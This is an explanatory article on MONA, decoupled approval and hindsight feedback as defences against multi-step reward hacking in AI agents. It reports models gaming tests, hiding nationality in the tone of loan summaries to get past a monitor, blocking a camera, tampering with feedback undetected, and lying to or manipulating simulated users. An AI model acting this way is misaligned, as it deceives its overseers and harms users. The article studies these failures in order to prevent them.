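The proof also requires that approval not depend on the action's consequences. If the evaluator sees those consequences before giving approval, an arrow runs from $s_{i+1}$ to $r_i^A$, and the agent again has a reason to control what happens next. In one experiment, reward hacking returned when the researchers computed approval by letting a frozen model finish the task.

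### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks designed to make multi-step reward hacking possible and easy to observe. In the first, a programming task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a problem, writes ten tests and then writes code. A fixed copy of the same model scores each test's validity and correctness, but not how much of the problem the tests cover. The code earns a reward for the fraction of these tests it passes.

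Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the full problem. Its recorded reward was high, but it did badly on high-quality tests that it never saw in training. The MONA model had a lower recorded reward but did better on those unseen tests. This pattern held on average over ten training runs per method. Both models tried easy tests during training, so MONA's advantage didn't come from never encountering the hack.

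The setting is somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They think this affected learning in subtle ways. According to their later update, *MONA Three Month Later*, the model hardly ever tried to hack in early versions of the task, and both methods produced safe behaviour. Ordinary training rewards multi-step hacks, but it can reinforce one only after the agent has tried it.

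In the second task, the model reads an invented loan application, summarises it for a later decision, and then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. By construction, the applicant's nationality predicts the correct answer every time, while cash flow (whether income exceeds expenses) predicts it 70% of the time. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A model that relies on cash flow alone therefore averages

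$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

A monitor, again a fixed copy of Gemini, reads the summary and penalises any mention of nationality or hint about it. The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored well above that, which was not possible from cash flow alone, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinarily trained model's score dropped sharply and the MONA model's hardly moved.

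The ordinary model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. One pair of summaries describes a teacher who earns \$61,468 a year and spends \$61,113. The summary of the Welsh version, which the model should accept, describes these figures as a sign of very low debt relative to income. The summary of the English version, which it should reject, describes them as leaving "very little disposable income".

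Learning to evade a monitor doesn't fully explain this behavior. In one run, the researchers had accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, yet the results were almost the same. They suspect that Gemini's earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality, so a coded signal was easier to learn than an open one. The code was still a two-step hack, because it earned reward only when the later decision used it.

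The third task is a small gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The task ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole, so the intended solution earns just under 1 point. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes into the hole and earn nearly 2 points.

Here the researchers varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With one step, as in MONA, the agent pushed a single box into the hole, but with a longer horizon it learned to block the camera. When they made the approval less accurate by adding random noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, though, there was some horizon at which it performed well without hacking. *MONA Three Month Later* adds a test that started with an agent that already blocked the camera, and training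 with MONA stopped it from doing so.

The gridworld test was favorable to MONA, though, because the researchers worked out the best policy for pushing exactly one box into the hole and based approval on how well each action served that policy. They also prove that MONA finds the best policy for the recorded reward if approval equals the future reward that this policy would earn. In the gridworld, that policy blocks the camera, so approval of that kind would teach the hack. Making the agent look only one step ahead therefore protects the evaluator only if the approval reflects what the evaluator really wants.

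### Why rating each step is not enough

The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received identical feedback in all three main comparisons, as Shah confirms in the discussion of *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, 2025), a summary of the paper. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of passing later reward back to earlier actions during training. They don't compare an evaluator who sees outcomes with one who doesn't. The MONA agent still learned from outcomes at the last step, such as whether its code passed the tests or whether its loan decisions were right.

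The loan experiment also shows that rating each step separately doesn't prevent the problem. The monitor rated the summaries written by the loan model with ordinary training and passed almost all of them, even though they contained a code that helped the model use nationality in its decisions. The coded summaries led to better-scoring decisions, and ordinary training added the reward for those decisions to the reward for the summaries themselves.

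Shah describes the source of the feedback and the passing back of reward as two largely independent choices:

| | Training uses only the action's own rating | Training also uses later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator predicts what an action will lead to | MONA | Step-by-step feedback with ordinary reinforcement learning |
| The evaluator has seen what it led to | Approval after watching the results | Outcome rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning |

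Some older systems already fall in the top left. Uesato and colleagues treated every reasoning step as a separate episode (last row of the table of mathematics results), so later scores did not affect the rewards for earlier steps. RLHF for chatbots is also close to MONA when people rate one reply at a time. Unlike these systems, MONA can add approval to an environment's own reward and, if the developer accepts more risk, look a few steps ahead.

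### What the method gives up

A MONA agent will almost always earn less recorded reward than an ordinary one, because it isn't trying to maximise the total. If that reward is accurate, the MONA agent does worse at the task. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An evaluator who had to approve each move in advance would probably have taught the program not to play it. Rewarding the surprising strategy was safe because the final score in Go cannot be wrong. When the reward might be flawed, a strategy nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and Farquhar and colleagues don't expect people to be able to tell which.

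For this reason they advised against using MONA on 2025 systems. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and that more monitoring would be a better investment. They expect this to change as agents become more capable, partly because ordinary training can teach an agent to get past a monitor. They imagine an agent trained to make money that discovers it can send ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and training against the scanner teaches the agent to compress the code so the scanner misses it. MONA wouldn't teach this, because compressing the code doesn't make the action look more useful to an evaluator, even one who has never thought about compression.

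Developers also have to choose how much counts as one step. If a step is long enough, an agent can carry out a whole hack within it, and MONA gives no protection. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that simply listed the expected answer to each test. A penalty on long programs removed the incentive to do this, but MONA itself did not. The researchers advise making each step no larger than the evaluator can judge accurately, which may be very small for a highly capable agent.

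MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from training. Each action leading to a disastrous result might look best to the evaluator at the time. Or the agent might have acquired its own goals and take a single step that commits its later selves to them. *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* calls this a reasonable concern and credits it largely to a 2020 essay by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo.

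### Ngo's objections

Ngo's first objection is that myopic training makes the evaluator's job harder. Suppose an agent sends an email and the evaluator can't tell whether it was a good idea. In ordinary training, the evaluator can give it 0 for now and reward the agent when a helpful reply arrives, and the algorithm will credit the email. In myopic training, the evaluator has to judge the email immediately. To train an agent well this way, the evaluator must foresee every method the agent should learn, and so may need to be much more intelligent than the agent. Ngo thought that requiring evaluators to understand each move in advance would have set AlphaGo back by years or decades.

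Shah replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects anyway, because developers can't wait a hundred years to rate an action. He would rather leave the prediction to the evaluator than to an agent whose idea of a good result may be wrong. He also expects help from AI, such as hearing two models argue for and against an action, to keep evaluators more capable than the agent they train. This answers the objection only if such help works, and the method is of little use once an agent is clearly more capable than its evaluator.

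The second objection is that one-step training may not make any difference in principle. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for taking action $a$ in state $s$. For any such function, Ngo showed, there is an ordinary reward that favours the same behaviour:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose an action has an approval of 0.8 and leads to a state where the best next action has 0.5. With $\gamma = 1$, the action earns $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ now. The best that can follow is worth 0.5, which brings the total back to 0.8. An agent that looks far ahead to maximise $R$ therefore ranks actions exactly as a one-step agent ranks them by $M$. Either agent might do well by planning far ahead, so myopic training doesn't guarantee short-sighted thinking.

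Shah accepted the mathematics and the conclusion about thinking, but defended approval because people's mistakes are less dangerous when they give it. He argued that a small error in a reward for outcomes can make a disastrous plan earn the most reward, whereas a small error in approval usually makes the agent take a slightly worse action. His example is a boat-racing agent that went round in circles, which the reward function allowed, although a person watching would not have approved of each turn.

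MONA's experiments don't contradict Ngo's equivalence. They gave both agents the same reward, whereas his formula gives the ordinary agent a reward that subtracts the value of whatever comes next. But a developer who already has $M$ gains little by converting it to $R$. Shah points out that the agent would then have to work out again which actions deserve credit, even though the approval already provided that information. Ngo acknowledges that the equivalence fails if the agent can influence its own training. An agent that finds a way to raise its reward at a later step has a reason to seek out that step under ordinary training, but not under myopic training.

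Ngo didn't think this exception mattered much for tampering with the training code, because an agent is unlikely to discover how to do that by trial and error. He was more concerned about agents manipulating people, and argued that myopic training doesn't prevent it. His example is an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, a diligent evaluator predicts the rest of the book. If the prediction is accurate enough, it includes the propaganda, which may persuade the evaluator to rate the paragraph more highly.

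A vaguer prediction would be safer, but Ngo doubts it would be enough for difficult work. To approve making a particular rocket bolt, the evaluator has to foresee in detail how the agent will use it months later. He thinks engineering generally depends on exact details more than persuasion does, so an evaluator who can predict well enough to supervise the rocket can probably be manipulated too. I find this less convincing than his point about cost, because an evaluator can check a bolt against a design without imagining every later message from the agent. MONA's experiments don't settle the question, because their evaluators judged narrow properties, such as whether a test was valid, and never had to imagine a long persuasive plan.

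Ngo also considered a compromise in which the evaluator watches the whole task and then rates each action separately. This would make the ratings better informed. But if the agent's actions had tricked the evaluator into admiring the final result, the evaluator would approve of every action that led to it, and training would reinforce the trick much as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Shah agreed that if evaluators worry that an agent could manipulate them over a certain number of steps, they should rate its actions before that many steps have passed. He would probably still let evaluators see the immediate result of each action when an agent operates a computer, because he thinks this is safe and would prevent many simple mistakes.

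## How far approval can depend on outcomes

The page that loads after an agent's click is already a consequence of the action, and an evaluator could also see later ones, such as the next ten pages or the finished booking. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, which depend on outcomes to different degrees. The safest uses only the evaluator's own prediction, and the last amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. In general, they expect agents to earn more recorded reward as approval depends more on outcomes, but also to find more strategies that people can't understand.

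### Six ways to rate a shortlist

Suppose the hotel assistant sends a shortlist of hotels, and someone picks one and books it. The task earns a high score if the booking site shows a confirmed room for under $150. One hotel, the Bellevue, has a faulty system that confirms bookings even when the hotel is full. The evaluator doesn't know about the fault. How much the assistant can gain by listing the Bellevue depends on how the evaluator rates the shortlist.

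**The evaluator predicts how they would finish the task themselves.** They imagine choosing a hotel from the list and booking it. They don't know about the fault, so it doesn't raise their approval of the Bellevue, although a flattering description still might. This is one of the safest options and the most restrictive. For example, an evaluator who speaks no Portuguese will see no use in listing a hotel that takes bookings only by phone in Portuguese.

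**The evaluator predicts how useful the shortlist will be to the assistant.** An assistant that speaks Portuguese now gets credit for the hotel that takes phone bookings, but still none for the Bellevue's fault. The assistant could gain by exaggerating what it will be able to do later. Farquhar and colleagues expect this kind of approval to be the right approach in many cases, and they treat the ratings in their main experiments as examples of it.

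**The evaluator asks someone better at predicting**, such as a research team or a prediction market where traders bet on the final score. Traders who know the site may notice that the Bellevue always scores well and bet accordingly, without telling the evaluator why. An accurate forecast reproduces any flaws in the score, so when the evaluator uses it as approval, training teaches the assistant to list the Bellevue, although nobody has observed a booking.

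**The evaluator finishes the task and sees the result.** They make the booking from the shortlist themselves, in a realistic simulator or on the real site. If they would almost never choose the Bellevue, its fault barely affects the approval. But the assistant can make them more likely to choose it by listing it first and praising its breakfast, and they may then complete the hack without realising it.

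**The assistant finishes the task in a simulator.** If the simulator is perfect, the assistant's incentives are similar to those in ordinary reinforcement learning, because it can both list the Bellevue and book it. If the simulated site lacks the fault, training can't reward the assistant for exploiting it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this better than nothing, but a developer could just as well run ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator.

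**The assistant actually finishes the task.** The evaluator waits for the final score and uses it to work out how much credit the shortlist deserves, as an ordinary algorithm would, so the one-step training gives no protection.

This ranking is based on reasoning about incentives. Farquhar and colleagues leave most of the measurement to future work, but they did test one case in which approval came from a real outcome.

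### When a frozen model finishes the task

The researchers used the loan task again, but this time a frozen model, whose weights no longer changed, read each summary and made the decision. The score of that decision was the summary's approval. The model in training therefore had no later step of its own to prepare for, and the frozen model could not learn to read a code.

The model quickly learned to exploit this arrangement. It varied the summary's tone with the applicant's nationality, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the decisions changed too. This didn't happen when a language model rated the summaries without seeing any decision.

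A code needs two parties who know it, but an unfavourable description makes most readers more likely to reject an applicant. A small effect on the reader can be worth a lot. Suppose the frozen model follows cash flow, which is right 70% of the time, but the tone, by hinting at nationality, corrects half of the decisions in which cash flow is misleading. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, and the average score rises from 0.4 to

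$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times (-1) = 0.7.$$

The training algorithm then reinforces slanted summaries, even though every summary earns its reward immediately.

Farquhar and colleagues also used a frozen decision maker to examine what the model learns under ordinary training. The model first learned a way of using nationality that needed little coordination between the summary and the decision, and later learned a better one that required coordination. Freezing the decision maker rules out the later strategy but leaves the earlier one available.

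### Rating an action the agent did not take

The frozen-model test has something in common with decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in their 2020 work on tampering. They start from an agent that describes each action to a person and waits for a rating before doing anything. That protects the rating from the action, but the agent has to stop at every step until the person answers. Decoupled approval aims for the same protection without the wait:

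1. In state $s$, the algorithm draws an action $a$ and a query $k$ independently from the agent's current policy.
2. The agent carries out $a$.
3. The evaluator rates how good $k$ would be in state $s$.
4. The algorithm uses this rating to make $k$ more or less likely in future.

If $k$ were always the same action as $a$, this would be ordinary training on approval. The independent draw matters because $a$ may have tampered with the rating. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the evaluator's honest rating and $s'$ the state after the agent has acted. Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds some amount $c_{s'}$ to whatever rating arrives, regardless of which action the evaluator is rating. The average change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is then proportional to

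$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[c_{s'}\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right].$$

The first term is the update that training on honest ratings would produce. The second contains all the effects of tampering, and it splits into a product because $a$ and $k$ are independent. Its last factor is always zero because probabilities sum to one, so a bonus given equally to every action favours none of them. Tampering therefore has no effect on the average update.

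Suppose an assistant can either book a room, which has an honest rating of 1, or edit the ratings file to raise the next rating by 10, which has an honest rating of 0. It does each half the time. If the evaluator rates the action the assistant took, booking is rated 1 and editing is rated 10, so training favours editing. With decoupling, the assistant edits the file half the time whichever action the evaluator is rating. Booking then averages $1 + 5 = 6$ and editing $0 + 5 = 5$, so training favours booking.

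Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so the agent can change it by pushing or throwing a block. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, which made no attempt to penalise tampering. These are the results for the main task, with the approval methods in their policy-gradient versions:

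| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval matched that rate, but most of the fall in tampering, from 78% to 18%, came with one-step approval, before any decoupling. Agents trained with one-step approval didn't go looking for the blocks, but they did pick them up when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed the reward for doing so. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering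 from 26% to 12%, which is still above the accidental rate.

The second row shows the risk of relying on detection. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The guarantee fails if an action raises its own rating in particular. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing, and they think the assumption that rules them out is too strong for many real settings. Suppose editing the file adds 10 only when the evaluator is rating file editing. An assistant that edits half the time then gets an average of 5 for editing and 1 for booking, so training makes it edit more. If it edits only 5% of the time, editing averages 0.5 and training still favours booking. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupling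 may keep working while self-aggrandizing actions are rare, but they haven't proved it. Persuasion could easily be self-aggrandizing. An assistant that convinces its evaluator that flattery is good for users raises the rating of flattery but not of other actions.

Decoupled approval also takes a lot of training. Most of the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps in simulation, with a network instead of a person giving approval. Evaluators may also find it harder to rate an action the agent never took, because they have to imagine what it would have led to.

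A frozen model that finishes the task doesn't provide this kind of independence. Its weights don't depend on the agent in training, but its decision depends on the summary it reads, and that decision determines the summary's rating. To decouple the loan task, a developer could have the agent write two summaries of the same application, one for the decision maker and one for an evaluator to rate. A slanted tone in the second summary couldn't raise its rating by changing the decision, because the decision maker wouldn't read it. Even with decoupling, the tone could still influence the evaluator.

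### A pilot with learned approval

Uesato and colleagues used approval from a network that had seen the true rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues based their gridworld approval on the best policy for the intended task. Real developers have neither such a network nor the best policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined approval that is a learned estimate, using the gridworld in which an agent can block a camera and push two boxes into the hole instead of one.

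Heath first checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Under ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, it never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. These figures confirm the published contrast, but they come from the original runs, so they aren't an independent replication.

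For the new runs, Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded behaviour. One estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to be part of a hack. Approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent trained on this approval never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

That zero is weak evidence because the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can rarely push one box into the hole will rarely block the camera and push in two. Longer training might have taught it the task or the hack. Most of the results also come from single runs, and Heath says insufficient training could explain them. The approval may also have been too weak a signal to teach either behaviour.

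Approval of this kind also requires someone who can already tell which runs were hacks, because the classifier has to learn from examples, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can tell. Heath left approval based on simulated outcomes for future work, so the riskier forms of approval on the list remain largely unmeasured.

### Seeing one step ahead

After the MONA paper came out, a reader on an online forum asked how the method would work for an agent that uses a computer. The reader argued that if judges never see what an action does, training might produce actions that look good to the judges but don't get anything done.

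Shah replied that he wouldn't expect a weak agent to fool its evaluators in this way, though they would sometimes approve a wrong action by mistake. Suppose an agent is booking a table at a restaurant and the evaluator carelessly approves a click on "Menu". The evaluator can see the history of the task, so at the next step they will approve going back, and then a click on "Book". Shah thought the agent could end up somewhat inefficient, sometimes following the wrong link, but not useless. He didn't say how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes.

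The example works because the next page reveals the mistake. In the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues, nothing revealed wrong answers, and even a small model became better at getting evaluators to accept them. An agent may not need to be very capable to mislead an evaluator who never finds out about earlier mistakes.

Shah suggested showing evaluators the immediate result of each action, which should prevent errors like the click on "Menu". He also suggested that developers group actions as small as a single click into steps of perhaps a hundred.

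Each suggestion makes sense on its own, but they can conflict. If a step is a single click, the agent can hardly change what the next page shows. But over a step of a hundred clicks, it could fail to book a hotel, create a calendar entry with an invented reservation number, and finish with the calendar open on the screen. The evaluator would see the immediate result of the step, but the agent would have staged it. Developers who show evaluators the result of a step therefore have to keep the step too short for the agent to fake that result, though evaluators may need a longer step to judge it.

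### Hindsight simulation and the loan test compared

Farquhar and colleagues cite their frozen-model result as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail. They think RLHS addresses flattery, a one-step problem, with a method that can encourage multi-step hacks. For future systems more capable than people, they would rather keep outcomes out of the rating and deal with flattery in other ways, such as giving evaluators better help.

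In both the shop and the loan test, the agent writes a message, another model reads it and makes a decision, and the result depends on facts that the agent can't change. Liang and colleagues can hide the conversation from the model that simulates the result, but the customer still reads the conversation before deciding what to buy.

| Method | Outcome behind the rating | What the agent can still gain by influencing |
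|---|---|---|
| MONA with predicted approval | None | The evaluator's prediction |
| Decoupled approval | None for the action the evaluator rates | Ratings of one particular kind of action |
| Frozen model finishes the task | The score of the frozen model's decision | That decision |
| Hindsight simulation | The simulated result of the customer's decision | That decision |

The shop nevertheless produced more honest chatbots, while the loan test produced biased decisions. One reason is that the chatbot is supposed to influence what customers buy, and a customer who ends up with the right television has usually had good advice. The loan model was supposed to leave nationality out of its summaries, but the frozen model's score counted only correct decisions, regardless of how it reached them.

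The training also differed. The chatbot learned from customer preferences collected in advance, so it couldn't test thousands of phrasings on the customer model and keep the ones that led to the best purchases. In the loan test, the frozen model's decisions supplied the reward throughout training, so the model being trained could learn which phrasings changed those decisions. The shop experiments don't show what a chatbot would learn if it were trained that way.

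### Whether steering the outcome is the problem

Much of the evidence fits the hypothesis that evaluators can safely see an outcome as long as the agent's output can't steer the process that generates it. In the shop, the chatbot couldn't alter the facts about a product, and it stopped benefiting from false claims about them. The loan model could steer the frozen model's decision, and hacking returned. In the apple world, for at least one of the two learning algorithms, tampering fell to the rate expected by accident once the rating no longer applied to the action that might have altered it.

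But the chatbot also steered the customer's decision, usually to the customer's benefit. Steering causes harm only if the score also leaves out something the evaluator cares about. In the loan test, it left out the use of nationality. In the shop, partial hindsight left out the items the customer didn't buy, so the chatbot wasn't penalized for selling the overpriced dishwasher. The customer model's written explanation was that it had no information about the other two options and had to take the only one it knew to be suitable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

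The prediction market complicates the hypothesis in a different way. Nobody runs the process, so the agent has no actual outcome to steer. But it can still benefit from a forecast of its output's effects, if the forecasters are good enough to notice the hack and have no reason to report it. Hiding real outcomes from the evaluator therefore isn't enough to prevent manipulation if the evaluator relies on accurate forecasts of them.

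In both the shop and the loan task, a developer could supply the missing information. With full hindsight, the customer would learn about the cheaper dishwasher. For the loans, a developer could change the nationality on each application and penalise the model whenever its decision changed as a result. But this requires someone to already suspect that nationality affects the decisions. A developer who didn't suspect this would see only that the loan decisions were getting better.

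## When the evaluator is changed by what happened

A shopper who finds out about a cheaper dishwasher can lower a rating of the assistant that was too generous. This works because the shopper still wants what they wanted when they asked for help. But an assistant can also change what people want. Someone who has spent a year with an assistant that praises their every impulse may end up sincerely pleased with both the impulses and the assistant. They have seen everything that happened and remember it correctly, so showing it to them again won't lower their rating.

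### The paperclip advertisement

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) came across this problem while working on a different one in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan they like best. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos look just as good. The model must in some sense contain knowledge of the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted the video. They call the problem of getting the model to report such facts eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

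Solving ELK would expose a forged video, but it wouldn't stop what they call subtle manipulation. In their example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement, carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants to fill the world with paperclips. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes their time to making them. If the AI scores outcomes by what the viewer thinks then, showing the advertisement scores very well. The viewer can review those five years of thinking without noticing anything wrong.

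Jonathan Uesato, first author of the work on decoupled approval, took up this example in a forum post of 6 January 2022, *Importance of foresight evaluations within ELK* (Uesato, 2022). He points out that the scheme for the vault combines two kinds of feedback. The prediction model learns in hindsight, by trying actions and observing the results. But people choose between plans in foresight, by looking at predicted results before the AI does anything. A person who saw a prediction of the viewer's later life would reject the advertisement today. If the developer waited five years and asked the viewer, the viewer would give the advertisement the highest rating. Honest answers about the camera wouldn't help, because the happy paperclip maker on the screen is real.

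In this scheme, an evaluator using foresight may see a detailed forecast of the consequences, but those consequences haven't changed the evaluator yet. Ngo's example of the propaganda novel suggests a limit to this protection. If the forecast includes the advertisement and the evaluator watches it, the evaluator may come to like paperclips too.

### Hindsight creep

Almost anyone today can see that something has gone wrong with the paperclip maker. A future with unfamiliar technologies, ideologies and social norms would be much harder to judge. An evaluator today might not be able to tell whether its inhabitants were happy because things had gone well or because something had manipulated them, and might be tempted to pick the future whose inhabitants seem happiest. Uesato calls this hindsight creep. The evaluator still rates the action in advance, but the rating now depends on the opinions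 of people whom the action will have changed.

Hindsight can also enter through the material that evaluators see. An evaluator shown predicted video of a user's daily life can judge that life by their own standards, but an evaluator shown only a prediction of the review the user will write in a year can do little more than copy the score. Predicted video of the user typing the review would be no better. An agent that learns to make its users write glowing reviews would gain as much from the predicted reviews as it would if the developer waited a year for the real ones.

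One way to avoid this is to ask people in one possible future to rate a different one. An agent then gains nothing by manipulating the people in the future it brings about. But the raters again have to judge a world very unlike their own, so Uesato expects them to need much the same help as people rating in foresight, such as AI systems that debate a plan in front of them.

Christiano replied in the comments and accepted most of the argument. He agreed that ELK doesn't directly prevent manipulation and that deferring to future people brings the problem back. He also agreed that people in 2022 couldn't judge a realistic distant future. He disagreed about how hard the necessary foresight would be. He compared it to deciding what to do tomorrow and then trusting tomorrow's self to decide about the day after. Someone in 2028 checks that 2029 is going well, and the person in 2029 then judges 2030.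 Meanwhile the AI keeps people safe, so their judgement doesn't have to improve as fast as the AI does.

Under this proposal, evaluators would decide in advance which influences they wanted, so they wouldn't have to recognise manipulation. Christiano admitted that choosing these influences in advance may be hard, because people's views normally develop through contact with others, some of whom are competing to persuade them. He called the process "a bit scary" but thought it no worse than the way people already steer their lives from year to year.

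Short steps deal with the advertisement's five-year jump if each person in the chain judges the next one well. But an agent could pass every check by changing its user slightly each day, by an amount the previous day's user didn't mind. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that small errors could send the process off course, though they consider this risk essentially unavoidable, with or without AI.

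Christiano and colleagues also suggest comparing many possible futures. Before seeing any advertisement, the viewer has no strong preference among thousands of possible advertisements. After seeing almost any of them, the viewer would still think little of a life spent on paperclips. The one version of the viewer who disagrees is an outlier, so the AI can discount that opinion without knowing how the advertisement works. But the unusual version isn't always the manipulated one. Suppose people slowly lost their reason in any air except the ordinary kind. An AI that compared many atmospheres would find that the sane version was the outlier. They would therefore also favour conditions close to those that people are adapted to.

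### Three ways to score the same three days

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that one fixed reward function describes what a person wants. The paper lets the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects their ratings, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change $\theta$, so the developer has to decide whether to use the ratings of the person as they are at the start, at each moment or at the end.

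In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates a day without them 10 and a day with them −100. If the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates a day with them 100 and a day without them −100. A day without them turns him back into his old self.

Let $a_t$ be the system's action on day $t$, and let $\theta_0$ be Bob's state at the start and $\theta_3$ his state after three days. The three ways to score those days are

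$$\sum_{t=0}^{2} R_{\theta_0}(a_t), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{2} R_{\theta_t}(a_t), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{2} R_{\theta_3}(a_t).$$

| What the system does for three days | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Shows conspiracy theories | −300 | 100 | 300 |

Scoring by initial preferences favours leaving Bob alone, and the other two methods favour converting him. Under current preferences, conversion scores -100 on the first day and 100 on each later day, so it beats doing nothing only if the system looks at least three days ahead. Over two days it totals 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing.

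If Bob's final preferences determine the rating, the system can gain from converting him within a single day. Bob gives that day 100 if he has been converted, whereas without conversion he gives a day without conspiracy theories 10. Training that looks only one step ahead, as MONA's does, therefore wouldn't protect Bob if he gave his rating after watching. He has to give it before the system changes him.

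Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about current preferences, for simple cases with two states of mind and no way back from the second. If the changed person's long-run average rating is higher than the unchanged person's could ever be, a system that looks far enough ahead will do best by changing the person, because any loss in ratings from making the change happens only once and the higher ratings continue afterward.

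One defense of the total of 100 is that each moment should count as the person experiences it. If conversion were really so bad for Bob, his present self should have scored it much lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the later Bob could then raise his own score to outweigh the earlier one, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the two Bobs' ratings also assumes that a point means the same to both, which philosophers dispute.

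Existing training methods correspond roughly to these three choices. A recommender system that trains on clicks uses current preferences, because each click depends on what the user prefers at the time. A developer who fits a reward model once and then optimises long conversations against it uses something like initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues place ordinary RLHF closest to final preferences, since people compare replies after reading them. A single reply usually has little time to change a rater's values, though it can flatter them or mislead them about the facts.

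### Changes that people would welcome

Since initial preferences protected Bob, a developer might want to use them everywhere. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and rates a nudge 100, even for times when she is tired and doesn't want one.

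Judging outcomes by initial preferences would leave Diana on the couch. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her and would still object to what happened to Bob, but a rule that uses only the ratings has to treat the two cases alike. Somebody has to decide which changes are legitimate. Even in Diana's case the answer isn't obvious, because she may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

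Initial preferences can also preserve a change that already happened. If the developer collects Bob's ratings while he is a conspiracy theorist, those ratings favour keeping him one, even if he later begins to doubt the theories. Collecting new ratings periodically may not help, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for the same thing again. In a similar example, a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may go on encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have started to question them.

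Fixing the preferences in advance doesn't guarantee that the system won't change them. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that scores everything by that ambition will push him into poetry. He then finds that he hates it, but the system keeps pushing because it counts only his original ambition.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules and find faults in every one. One rule uses the preferences that the person would have developed without the system. This lets people change their minds by themselves, but the system still pushes Derek into poetry and no longer helps people change for the better. The most cautious rule allows an influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all. This protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana. It could also prevent much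 of the benefit of a tutor or a therapist, whose job is partly to change people.

### Training on the user's own ratings

Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns when its users' ratings can reward harmful influence. The dishonest booking assistant came from one of their four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
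| Booking | A conversation that mentions no error | To lie about the booking or discourage the trip |
| Advice | A pleasant experience after following the advice | To push users towards harmful actions |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree even with extreme views |

The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, simulated users rated conversations with the latest version of the model, which then trained on the conversations they had rated highest and lowest. Apart from some of the advice, the harmful behaviour was new, and it became more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned it.

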